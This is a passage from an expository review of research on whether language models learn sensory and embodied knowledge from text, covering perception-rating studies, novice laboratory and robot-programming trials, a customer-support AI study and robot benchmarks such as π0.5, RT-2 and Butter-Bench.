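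A more direct approach is to ask questions that people answer from experience, such as which of four fruits has the roughest skin. This tests whether a model can use what it has learned. But a model may answer correctly because its training text described pineapples as rough, and a wrong answer is consistent with all three explanations.

### Colours, notes and flavours

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked three OpenAI models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, sounds or tastes. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were trained only on text, while GPT-4 was also trained on images. Each prompt described the two items in words or symbols and included three human ratings as examples. The researchers averaged ten answers per pair and correlated the averages with people's ratings.

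| Items compared | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Musical pitches | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness of tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Spoken consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Tastes | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Sounds of instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The correlation of 0.57 for consonants is better than it looks. When Marjieh and colleagues split the human raters into two halves, the halves correlated at only 0.46 for consonants, compared with 0.90 for pitch. The human ratings for consonants and pitch were new, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. For colours, all three models' ratings correlated with people's at above 0.6.

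GPT-3's similarity ratings for pitch are especially clear evidence of what text can convey. A note an octave above another has twice its frequency, and Western listeners hear the two as alike. When the researchers placed the notes in space so that those GPT-3 rated as similar were close together, the notes formed a spiral with one turn per octave, although GPT-3 had never processed sound. However, books on music state that notes an octave apart sound alike, and GPT-4 mentioned octaves and frequency ratios when the researchers asked it to explain its ratings. The models may therefore have been applying written music theory rather than tacit knowledge.

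The colour test has a similar weakness. The prompts gave colours as hex codes, which specify the amounts of red, green and blue. In #FF0000, for example, red is at its maximum and the other two are at zero. A model could therefore judge similarity partly by comparing numbers.

A colour-naming experiment is harder to explain this way. Researchers gave people and models 330 colours and 15 names to choose from. Russian has separate basic words for dark and light blue. GPT-4 reproduced much of the difference between Russian and English naming, even though the colour codes were the same in both languages. Agreement between its English names and people's was 0.59, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The text-only models GPT-3.5 and GPT-3 scored 0.50 and 0.39, and two groups of people agreed with each other at about 0.73.

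Marjieh and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains. Only the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 results can provide such a bound, because GPT-4 may also have learned from images. The researchers doubt that images explain GPT-4's advantage, because its correlation rose about as much for pitch and taste (0.16 each) as for colour (0.15). *The Grounding Gap* cites earlier work by Abdou and colleagues, from 2021, in which language models recovered aspects of how people perceive colour from text alone.

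### Ratings of 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found clearer limits in a broader study, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 English words with people's ratings. Of the 18 features rated, seven were not directly sensory, such as how pleasant a word is or how easy it is to imagine. Six concerned the senses, including awareness of the body's internal state, and five concerned movement of different parts of the body.

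When first asked about senses and movement, the models replied that they had no body. The researchers therefore asked how much "human beings" experience each thing, and the models gave ratings. Without that change, the researchers could have mistaken a failure to elicit knowledge for a lack of knowledge.

Xu and colleagues then checked whether each model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of features on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

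| Model | Training data | Non-sensory (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Neither text-only model matched people on any sense or movement. Gemini did not match them either, so its training on images was not enough to close the gap.

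A second analysis compared how people and models arrange words by similarity, using all the features in a group together. Agreement was highest for non-sensory features and lowest overall for movement. In OpenAI's models, it fell by about 0.02 from non-sensory to sensory features, then by another 0.20 for movement. In Google's models, it fell by about 0.23 from non-sensory to sensory features and did not change significantly between sensory features and movement. Each company's figures average a text-only model with one trained on images, so they do not show how text-only models behave on their own.

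Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low agreement on movement. People may describe movement less often in writing, or concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. If the first is right, the information is only scarce in writing, so more text should help.

They also argue that images helped GPT-4. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports how closely the models' ratings of words correlated with people's on individual features. For how much people experience words by sight, the correlation was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. For leg and foot movement, it was 0.38 and 0.58. Across all 18 features, GPT-4 tended to improve more over GPT-3.5 when people's ratings of a feature more closely tracked their ratings of sight. This relationship explained 70% of the variation in improvement, but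 only 26% in the comparison between PaLM and Gemini.

Images are not the only difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, however. In ratings of taste, GPT-3.5's agreement with individual people was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with one another, while GPT-4's was almost level with it. People's ratings of taste are almost unrelated to their ratings of sight, so images probably don't explain that improvement. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) also found that larger OpenAI models gave ratings closer to people's, though all of them still differed from people more than people differed from one another.

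The most important comparison may be with DeepSeek-V3, a newer text-only model that Xu and colleagues report performed about as well as GPT-4. If so, much of what GPT-3.5 lacked was available in text, and GPT-3.5 had either not learned it or not used it. But a newer model's training text may include the published ratings, or answers written by multimodal models, which would give it indirect access to what those models learned from images. Xu and colleagues see this result as supporting their own conclusion, because DeepSeek-V3 still struggled with finer sensory and motor features.

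Ratings are also weak evidence of skill. Someone who rates "kick" highly for leg movement shows that they know what the word means, but not that they know how hard to kick a ball. Low agreement between a model's ratings and people's is therefore better evidence that the model lacks knowledge about bodies than high agreement is that it has practical knowledge.

### Questions about how words look and sound

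Lee and Lim (2024), in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, tested a more basic kind of knowledge, the visual and auditory properties of language itself, with a set of tasks called the H-Test. Some of the strongest commercial models of the time scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Scores did not change significantly with step-by-step reasoning, worked examples, or a switch from the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, a text-only model, to the 70-billion one.

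These results count against two easy ways of eliciting the knowledge, and against the idea that a moderately larger model would learn it. But they don't show that the information is missing from text. Capital letters are part of the text, and poems and rhyming dictionaries show which words sound alike. A network that receives whole words as tokens may still have trouble learning these properties.

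Lee and Lim compare the models to Mary, who learns about the world without normal sensory experience in a thought experiment that the philosopher Frank Jackson introduced in 1982. Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any. She would therefore pass a written test on colour, so her case concerns what experience adds beyond the right answers, which the models failed to give.

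The H-Test scores come from models that developers have since replaced. Newer models have overcome at least the best-known failures at counting letters, a task that also depends on the form of a word, so a score near chance in 2024 is not good evidence of a permanent limit.

### Does training on images help?

The best way to learn what images add is to compare a text-only model with a version of the same model also trained on images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, a study of 30 models on more than 1,700 test items.

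One part of the study tested whether models' word vectors placed each of 349 sensory adjectives closer to a synonym than to an opposite, such as "dry" closer to "waterless" than to "wet". BERT, a text-only model from 2018, scored highest, at 72%, while guessing would score 50%. Models trained on images did about as well as their text-only counterparts, or worse.

Many of the errors had little to do with the senses. The models placed "sugarless" closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened", probably because "sugarless" and "sugary" look alike. Common opposites such as "dry" and "wet" also appear in similar sentences. A model could therefore fail this test and still answer correctly when asked whether a sugarless drink tastes sweet.

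The other part had 1,400 multiple-choice questions without pictures. One asked whether a person's elbows are higher or lower than their hips when they stand with their hands behind their back. Others asked about the shape of a folded rectangle or which food is least likely to taste bitter. Yang and colleagues report results for four pairs of models, shown here as percentages of correct answers.

| Text-only model | Before images | After images | Gain |
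|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3 | 41.6 | 3.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0 | 45.6 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4 | 51.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.3 | 63.9 | 1.6 |

The average gain was 2.3 points. Making the text-only model larger helped much more. Qwen2, tuned to follow instructions, scored 47.8% with 7 billion parameters and 62.3% with 72 billion. If the two models trained on similar text, that text contained enough information to work out the answers to many of the questions the smaller model got wrong.

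The best model overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, compared with 86% for seven graduate students. It did better than the students on hearing, touch, taste and smell, at 91.6% to their 88.0%. The whole gap came from the visual questions, on which it scored 60% to their 85.2%. If a model trained on text and pictures mainly lacked the other senses, one would expect the opposite. But many of the visual questions required imagining how something would look when rotated or folded, while many of the non-visual questions compared familiar foods or objects that people write about. The gap may therefore reflect difficulty with spatial reasoning more than the sense involved.

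Yang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini, which had already learned from images, on some of the questions. Its score on the others rose from 58% to 79%, possibly because it already had relevant knowledge that it had not been using. But its score on questions about the attributes of colours rose from 57% to 100%, while people scored only 66%, so it may have learned how the test's writers classified colours instead of becoming better at imagining them. Similar training did not significantly help the Qwen2 models.

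Some visual facts may be rare in text because writers take them for granted. Yang and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which blind people had much more difficulty than sighted people sorting animals by colour. Blind people may seldom hear anyone mention the colour of a familiar animal.

### What text pretraining contributes to vision

Text can also prepare a model to learn from images. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, trained language models with between 340 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch on text alone. They then connected each one to a vision encoder, a network that turns a picture into vectors, and trained the combined system on a fairly small set of pictures and questions. By changing only the original text, they could see which kinds of writing helped with vision.

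Text that involved reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science, helped most with questions about pictures. In one set of experiments, scores on these questions kept rising until this kind of text made up about 75% of the training text. A small amount of text describing how things look was also important, but adding more soon stopped helping. The best blend in a later search had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description, but average scores across the blends in that search ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%.

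The benefit of reasoning text appeared with three different vision encoders, two of which had been trained without any text. It appeared mainly in tasks such as scientific diagrams, counting and spatial puzzles. Recognising objects and reading text in pictures depended more on the encoder and the later visual training. When Han and colleagues removed the training examples aimed at perception, scores on recognition and text reading fell most.

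The models in these experiments were trained only on text until the encoder was added, but they were scored after they had also been trained on pictures. The scores show that text teaches skills a model can apply to images, but not that it teaches what things look like. Han and colleagues cite stronger evidence of that visual knowledge from 2024, when language models wrote programs that drew scenes. A vision network trained on the resulting pictures then worked on real photographs.

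### Do text and image models converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that as networks trained on text and networks trained on images grow, they become more alike in how they measure the distance between items. The researchers suggested that both are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's idea of a perfect reality behind appearances. If they are right, what a model learns may eventually depend little on whether it trains on text or pictures.

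Their test uses pictures with captions. An image model finds the k pictures most similar to a given one, and a language model finds the k captions most similar to that picture's caption. The score is:

agreement = number of items in both lists / k

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia and set k to 10. If two of the ten pictures belong to two of the ten captions, agreement is 0.2.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with much larger collections. Agreement between OpenLlama, a text-only model, and DINOv2, an image model, was 0.135 with 1,024 pairs, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. With 15 million pairs, it fell to 0.008. Agreement between two networks of the same type was still 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the size of the collection alone does not explain the fall.

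In a small collection, an image model and a language model can agree on the nearest match for a car because there is only one other car. With millions of pictures, the image model's nearest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of nearest matches compared, k, to 1% of the collection, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

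Longer captions closed only part of the gap, and agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words. When Koepke and colleagues measured newer language models' ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, the trend that Huh and colleagues had reported did not continue. It partly continued on tests closer to predicting text.

This weakens the evidence for full convergence, but it doesn't show that text leaves out visual details, because two models can hold the same information and organize it differently. To show that the details are missing, researchers would have to find that no method could recover them from the language model's vectors. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also reports that vision and language models share subtle distinctions that match human judgments.

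The training method may explain part of the gap. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that under certain conditions, models trained separately on text and on images learn the same representation up to a rotation, which leaves the distances between points unchanged. JEPAs, the approach LeCun favours, predict an abstract representation of missing data instead of the data itself. A text-only JEPA with 109 million parameters scored 0.184 for alignment with vision, while the language model Qwen2.5-72B, more than 600 times its size, scored 0.154.

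That result favours the second explanation of failure, that the text contains the information but predicting the next token is a poor way to learn it. But the small model was trained on text that accompanied 940 million web images. Such text probably contains more description of what is visible than ordinary writing does, so the training data may explain some of the difference.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests whether the shared structure affects what models do. For each word, the researchers found the direction in a network's internal state that most increases its tendency to produce that word. Using only some of the words, they fitted one rotation between a text-only model and a model that accepts pictures. They then rotated a word's direction from the text-only model and added it to the other model's internal representation of part of a picture.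 That model reported a different object there, so the text-only model's representation of a word could replace a representation of something seen. This is stronger evidence than similar distances, but it concerns which object is present, not how the object feels or behaves.

### What images leave out

Images add information about appearance, but many facts about touch and action are not visible in them. A photograph of a closed jar looks the same whether the lid turns easily or is stuck, so more such photographs would not help a model tell the difference.

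Yang and colleagues give a related reason for the small gains in their experiment. Developers usually train these models on still pictures with captions, which capture surface features. People rarely write down what they would learn by handling the objects shown, and paying them to label all of it would be too expensive.

Pictures convey some information about touch. GPT-4's ratings of how much people experience what a word refers to by touch correlated with human ratings at 0.76. Xu and colleagues suggest that what the model learned from images carried over to touch, since people's ratings of touch and sight are related. Roughness is often visible, for example, but weight and temperature usually aren't.

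Video adds movement, and a straining hand gives some idea of how tight a lid is. But a model that learns only from video cannot try a different action. If the person in the video opens the jar with a firm grip, the video doesn't show whether a looser one would have worked. Yang and colleagues suggest adding data from touch sensors and motion capture, and training models together with agents, such as robots, that act in simulated or real surroundings.

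## Can a model's written advice pass on hands-on skill?

A model can describe a skill correctly without being able to teach it, just as a formula for steering a bicycle doesn't teach anyone to ride one. Tests of what models know about bodies and movement therefore don't show whether people can use a model's advice to do something with their hands.

When a reader fails at a task, the model's advice may have been wrong, or the reader may have misunderstood it or lacked the practice to carry it out. Only wrong advice suggests a gap in the model's knowledge. Most of the models in these experiments had also trained on images, so the results are mainly about how well people learn from a model's text and provide little evidence about what text-only training leaves out.

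### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). It was unclear whether this knowledge would help a beginner in a laboratory.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI tools. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five biology tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

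| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row, the main outcome, shows no benefit from the models. The group with models had more success growing cells, one of the core tasks, and finished it about six days sooner. The difference in success was statistically significant only among regular attenders, and excluding people who dropped out can undo the balance that random assignment creates.

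Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that help from a language model makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the interval includes a modest harm.

### What so few completions can rule out

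Only nine people completed the core tasks, so a change of one person in each group could have reversed the result. If five of the 77 people with models and four of the 76 in the other group had completed them, the completion rate would have been 23% higher in the group with models.

The usual measure is the risk ratio, which divides one group's completion rate by the other's:

(4 / 77) / (5 / 76) = 0.79

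Its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it, but it is evidence against a tripling. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

The trial shows more clearly how many novices succeed with a model's help. Four of the 77 novices in the group with models finished, or about 5% (95% interval roughly 1% to 13%). Hong and colleagues had planned for 40.4%, and experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey predicted 27%. Both figures were much too high for these novices using these models over eight weeks.

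More than half of the internet-only group grew cells successfully, so the small difference between the groups also doesn't mean that novices can learn only from a teacher in the room. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to judge cell health from a mentor. But these participants could watch videos, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any other resource, including any single model. This suggests that a demonstration conveys some things better than text, though Hong and colleagues did not test this by taking the videos away.

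### Where the novices went wrong

Many failures began before the participants did any practical work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) examines the conversations and laboratory notebooks of the group with models. It focuses on a task in which participants had to choose the right materials from a list, which requires only information and a computer.

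The original analysis counted 56 people as requesting the correct materials, but many of them requested several possibilities and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the practical work could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

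Lack of manual skill therefore explains less of the trial's result, because the models often gave wrong advice on a question that could be answered fully in writing. Practical difficulty was still a barrier, since 17 of the 29 people who chose correctly failed anyway. Those 29 may also have been more capable or careful than the others, in which case their 41% success rate is too high an estimate for the whole group.

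Novices were also ill-equipped to notice bad advice. A mentor beside them might have seen a mistake they did not know to mention, but a model could work only from what they typed or photographed. In the group with models, 40% never uploaded an image. Using the models more would probably not have solved the problem, since neither the amount of use nor the number of images predicted success at growing cells.

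### Programming a robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) found a larger improvement on a task that involved a physical machine, but most of the work was programming. Anthropic randomly divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. For one day in August 2025, both teams tried to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. They began with the manufacturer's hand controller, then wrote software to control the robot from a computer, and finally tried to make it find and retrieve the ball by itself.

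The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, compared with six for the other team, and took about half as long on the tasks that both completed. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. There were several ways to connect, and incorrect claims online led the team without Claude to discard the easiest one. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint, so the real advantage may be larger than measured.

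The team without Claude was faster at writing a program to steer the robot and at tracking the robot's position, although the Claude team's steering program was easier to use because it showed live video. Anthropic expected no benefit from Claude when people drove the robot by hand, and included that stage only to let them get used to the robot.

With one team in each condition, an unusually good or bad programmer could explain much of the difference. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so taking it away may have slowed them more than it would other people.

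The second phase tested what a newer model could do alone. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, connected a laptop running Claude Opus 4.7 to the robot and limited the human role to entering a prompt and approving steps. On the four programming tasks that both human teams had completed, the total times were:

| | Time |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
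| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Opus 4.7 still failed to bring the ball back because its program could get the robot behind the ball but could not control the push well enough. People with hand controllers had learned to control the push after some practice, by watching where the ball went and correcting the next movement. Neither phase tested whether Claude's advice could improve that skill.

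### Learning from skilled conversations

Written advice worked much better in a job that people do by writing. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) studied 5,172 customer-support agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a business software company. Some agents received a tool based on GPT-3 that suggested replies based on each conversation. Its developer had trained it on past conversations labelled with their outcomes, giving extra weight to conversations handled by top performers.

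The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet have it:

effect = change in output after getting the tool − change over the same period without it

The researchers also adjusted for each agent's experience. With the tool, agents resolved 0.30 more issues per hour, a 15% increase over the earlier average of 1.97. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%, while the best agents gained little and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

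Managers chose who got the tool first, so the experiment was not fully randomised. But a small randomised pilot gave similar results, as did an analysis designed to reduce the influence of the managers' choices.

To test whether novices had learned from the software or only pasted in its better replies, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at periods when it failed. Agents still worked faster than before they had the tool, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. Less skilled agents also began to use language more like that of skilled ones. These results suggest that the workers picked up some of the skill, but part of the overall gain may have come from finding ordinary facts faster, since the tool also linked to technical documents.

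An early abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Generative AI at Work* (2023), described the tool as spreading "potentially tacit knowledge". Top performers may not have been able to explain when they asked a clarifying question or how they calmed an angry customer, but the transcripts recorded them doing it. Training could therefore pick up patterns that nobody had stated, as it can with the order of adjectives in English. Agents could also use the suggestions immediately, because their next action was to send text.

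Laboratory work leaves a much poorer written record. A notebook may show that someone moved liquid from one tube to another, but it seldom includes how hard they pressed with their thumb or the small correction that prevented a spill. Even with a perfect description, the reader would still have to turn words into movements. The results might differ because the support tool was trained for one company's problems and its users already knew how to do the job. The strength of the model does not explain the difference, since the laboratory novices had much stronger models than GPT-3.

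### Written instructions from farmers

*Bridging the Embodiment Gap in Agricultural Knowledge Representation for Language Models* (Jindal, Ju and Lyu, 2025) compared a model's advice with experts' written advice, which the laboratory trial did not do. One group of novice gardeners followed ordinary instructions from a language model, another followed instructions from a system designed to add sensory detail, and a third followed instructions farmers had written. An ordinary answer about soil might mention a crumbly texture, while a more detailed one compared the soil to chocolate cake crumbs and described its smell and the mark it leaves on the palm.

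The more detailed instructions raised gardeners' accuracy at judging soil from 52% to 78% and their scores for tool technique from 61% to 87%. On four of five measures, gardeners using these instructions did not differ significantly from those using the farmers' instructions. If these results are right, ordinary model answers leave out useful information that text can convey.

The study is weak evidence, though. It gives the number of gardeners as 35 in one place and 89 in another. With about 30 people per group, researchers could also easily miss a real difference between the detailed instructions and the farmers' instructions.

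### Which tacit knowledge did the advice convey?

The laboratory trial bears most directly on somatic knowledge, or physical skill, which is one of Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge. Participants could repeat each task as often as they liked and test the result, so those who learned to grow cells probably acquired the movements through practice. Advice may have helped them practise the right things sooner. The mistakes in choosing materials are not evidence that a lack of physical skill held participants back, because choosing materials takes knowledge that people can put into words.

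Project Fetch mainly concerned relational knowledge, the kind that people could write down but often don't. Someone who had used the robot before could have named the easiest way to connect to it. Claude made this quicker to find out, but its failure to control the ball shows that knowing how to connect to a robot is not enough to use it skilfully.

The call-centre study involves both relational knowledge, such as which setting fixes a fault, and collective knowledge, such as how a frustrated customer will take a reply. The tool could learn useful parts of both from the transcripts. The gardening study falls between relational and somatic knowledge, because instructions can tell a beginner what good soil feels like, but the beginner still has to learn to recognise the feeling.

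### The missing trial with 2026 models

No published laboratory trial appears to have repeated Hong and colleagues' experiment with models from 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues report that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and expect that a new trial could show a larger benefit. As a rough upper estimate, if all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have completed that task instead of 12. Improved written advice could therefore make a large difference even if it taught no manual skill.

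Newer evidence about laboratory work doesn't test that prediction. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers used AI widely but got less help from it in the laboratory. These researchers were not novices learning a technique. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data, but no person has to act on the answers.

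A new trial could give one group of novices a model's written advice, a second group written answers from an experienced scientist, and a third group a scientist working beside them. If the first two groups did equally badly and the third did well, the main limit would be written advice itself rather than the model's knowledge.

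## What do robots gain from language models, and what do they lack?

The novices in the laboratory trial had to turn written advice into hand movements. Engineers who use a language model to control a robot have a similar problem, because a correct instruction such as "pick up the plate" does not specify how far each motor should turn. Many robots therefore have two levels of control. A language model chooses the next step, and a separate network, or another part of the same network, works out the movements.

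### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. The approach goes back to *RT-2* (2023), in which Google DeepMind adapted models that could already answer questions about pictures. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a later version from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Developers build such a model in four steps:

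1. They start with a vision-language model that has already learned from pictures and text on the web.
2. People operate robots by remote control, or teleoperation, while a computer records the camera images, the positions of the joints and the movements. Each recording also has a written instruction.
3. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded movements more probable, given the images and the instruction. This is the same method as pretraining on text, with movements in place of words.
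4. On the robot, the model receives the current images, outputs a short sequence of movements, then looks again and repeats.

A model can output a movement as tokens. Suppose a gripper can move up to 10 centimetres in either direction along one axis, and the developers divide that range into 256 steps of about 0.8 millimetres each. The model then chooses one of 256 tokens for that axis, as it would choose a word.

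Tokens make training fast, but producing them one at a time can be too slow for a moving robot. π0.5 sets 18 or 19 values, including joint angles, grippers and wheel speed, 50 times a second, which is at least 900 values a second.

Black and colleagues therefore use tokens in the first stage of training and add a smaller network for continuous movements in the second. This network uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and turns them into a movement. In training, a program mixes a recorded movement a with random noise ω:

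mixture = τ·a + (1 − τ)·ω

Here τ is between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the difference between the noise and the movement. Suppose a joint should turn 10 degrees and the noise is 2. With τ = 0.5, the mixture is 6 and the difference is 8. On the robot, the network starts from fresh noise and corrects it in ten steps. If the noise is again 2 and the network's predictions are perfect, each step adds 0.8 and the final value is 10.

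Starting from random noise also avoids the averaging in LeCun's example of the rolling ball. If half the recordings show an arm passing to the left of a vase and half to the right, averaging them would steer the arm into the vase. A network that starts from different noise each time can learn to pass on either side.

When someone tells π0.5 to clean a kitchen, it first writes a smaller task for itself, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the movements for that task. In probabilities:

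P(movements, subtask | images, instruction) = P(subtask | images, instruction) × P(movements | images, subtask)

Knowledge from the web can help a robot both choose a subtask and carry it out, but it helps more with the choice. A web page can show that plates belong in the sink, but it doesn't include the motor commands needed to put them there.

### What web knowledge adds

Developers can measure what a kind of data contributes by training a model without it. Black and colleagues did this with π0.5 and tested the resulting versions in mock homes that none of them had seen. The tasks were putting dishes in a sink, packing a drawer, putting away laundry and making a bed, with ten trials for each.

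Leaving out the web data (captions, questions about pictures and the locations of objects) made no statistically significant difference to these tasks, but it made the robot significantly worse at picking up a named object of a kind absent from the robot recordings. Leaving out recordings from other types of robot made it worse at both. Web data therefore helped the robot identify unfamiliar objects, while recordings from other robots also helped it handle familiar ones.

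Even the version without web data began as a vision-language model trained on the web, so the experiment shows only what further web training adds. *RT-2* includes a more drastic comparison with a model that never learned from the web. In the table, "robot data only" means a web-trained model then learned from robot recordings alone, and "robot and web data" means it learned from robot recordings and more web examples together. The scores are percentages, and each of the first three averages an easy and a hard version of the test.

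| Model | New objects | New backgrounds | New surroundings | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion parameters, no web pretraining | 5 | 23 | 0 | 9 |
| 5 billion, then robot data only | 31 | 64.5 | 29.5 | 42 |
| 5 billion, then robot and web data | 49 | 48 | 34 | 44 |
| 55 billion, then robot data only | 61 | 56.5 | 38 | 52 |
| 55 billion, then robot and web data | 66 | 72 | 49 | 63 |

Web pretraining raised the smaller model's overall score from 9% to 42%. Continuing to train on web data added 11 points for the larger model but only 2 for the smaller one, which improved on new objects but got worse on new backgrounds.

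These tests changed what the robot saw, so they do not show that web data taught it new ways to move. The 33-point gain from pretraining may come from facts the network learned about objects, from better general vision after training on millions of pictures, or from both. Because the pretraining included both pictures and text, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Passing the butter

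If language models mainly help a robot decide what to do, they should be good at directing a robot whose movements are simple. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, examined this in *Butter-Bench* (2025). They used a small wheeled robot with no arms that could carry things on a tray. The language model received photographs and a map, and could send commands such as "drive", "rotate" and "go to these coordinates". Ordinary navigation software controlled the wheels and avoided obstacles.

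The robot's job was to deliver butter to someone in an office. Sharrock and colleagues divided the job into five tasks, added a sixth combining them, and ran each model five times on every task. Three people operated the same robot through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts for the three best models and for people.

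| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 40 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 20 | 20 | 20 | 67 |
| Plan a long route in stages | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Make the whole delivery | 40 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
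| Average | 40 | 37 | 30 | 95 |

With 30 attempts per model, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 40% runs from about 25% to 58%. The three models may therefore be equally good, but the gap between them and people is far too large to be chance.

Some failures were spatial. Models often chose points in a straight line to the destination, ignoring the walls. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude Opus 4.1's 60% on long routes mostly to luck, because repeated failed attempts sometimes let the robot drift around the corner. In the package task, the same model turned the robot back and forth to get a better view of the right bag, lost track of where it was and gave up.

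Other failures involved people. Grok 4 sent the robot back to its dock six seconds after announcing the delivery, before anyone could have taken the butter. Text surely includes the idea that you should wait until someone has taken what you brought. As with the car wash, a model may have the relevant knowledge and not apply it. Asking each model in writing when a waiter should leave the table would help show whether it lacks the knowledge or fails to apply it.

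Training a model for robots did not help in this test. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained further on reasoning about physical surroundings, averaged 27%. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that such training does little for practical intelligence. But they suspect from the model's speed that it was built on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its size could explain part of why it scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

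The models also needed information about the robot's body. In earlier trials, a model tried to drive the robot down stairs until the researchers told it that the robot had wheels. One line of text fixed that mistake, but listing every physical limit of a more complicated robot would not be feasible.

All these models are from 2025 and their developers have since replaced them, so the 40% figure doesn't show what the best model could do in late 2026. Better planning might not help existing household robots much anyway. Sharrock and colleagues note that the language model the company Figure used in its humanoid robots had only 7 billion parameters at the time, and they infer that movement, rather than planning, limited tasks such as unloading a dishwasher.

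### The 100,000-year estimate

One explanation for robots' difficulty with movement is that there is little data to train them on. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperation recordings he knew of amounted to about one year. At that rate, he writes, it would take 100,000 years to produce a robot with as much training data as ChatGPT.

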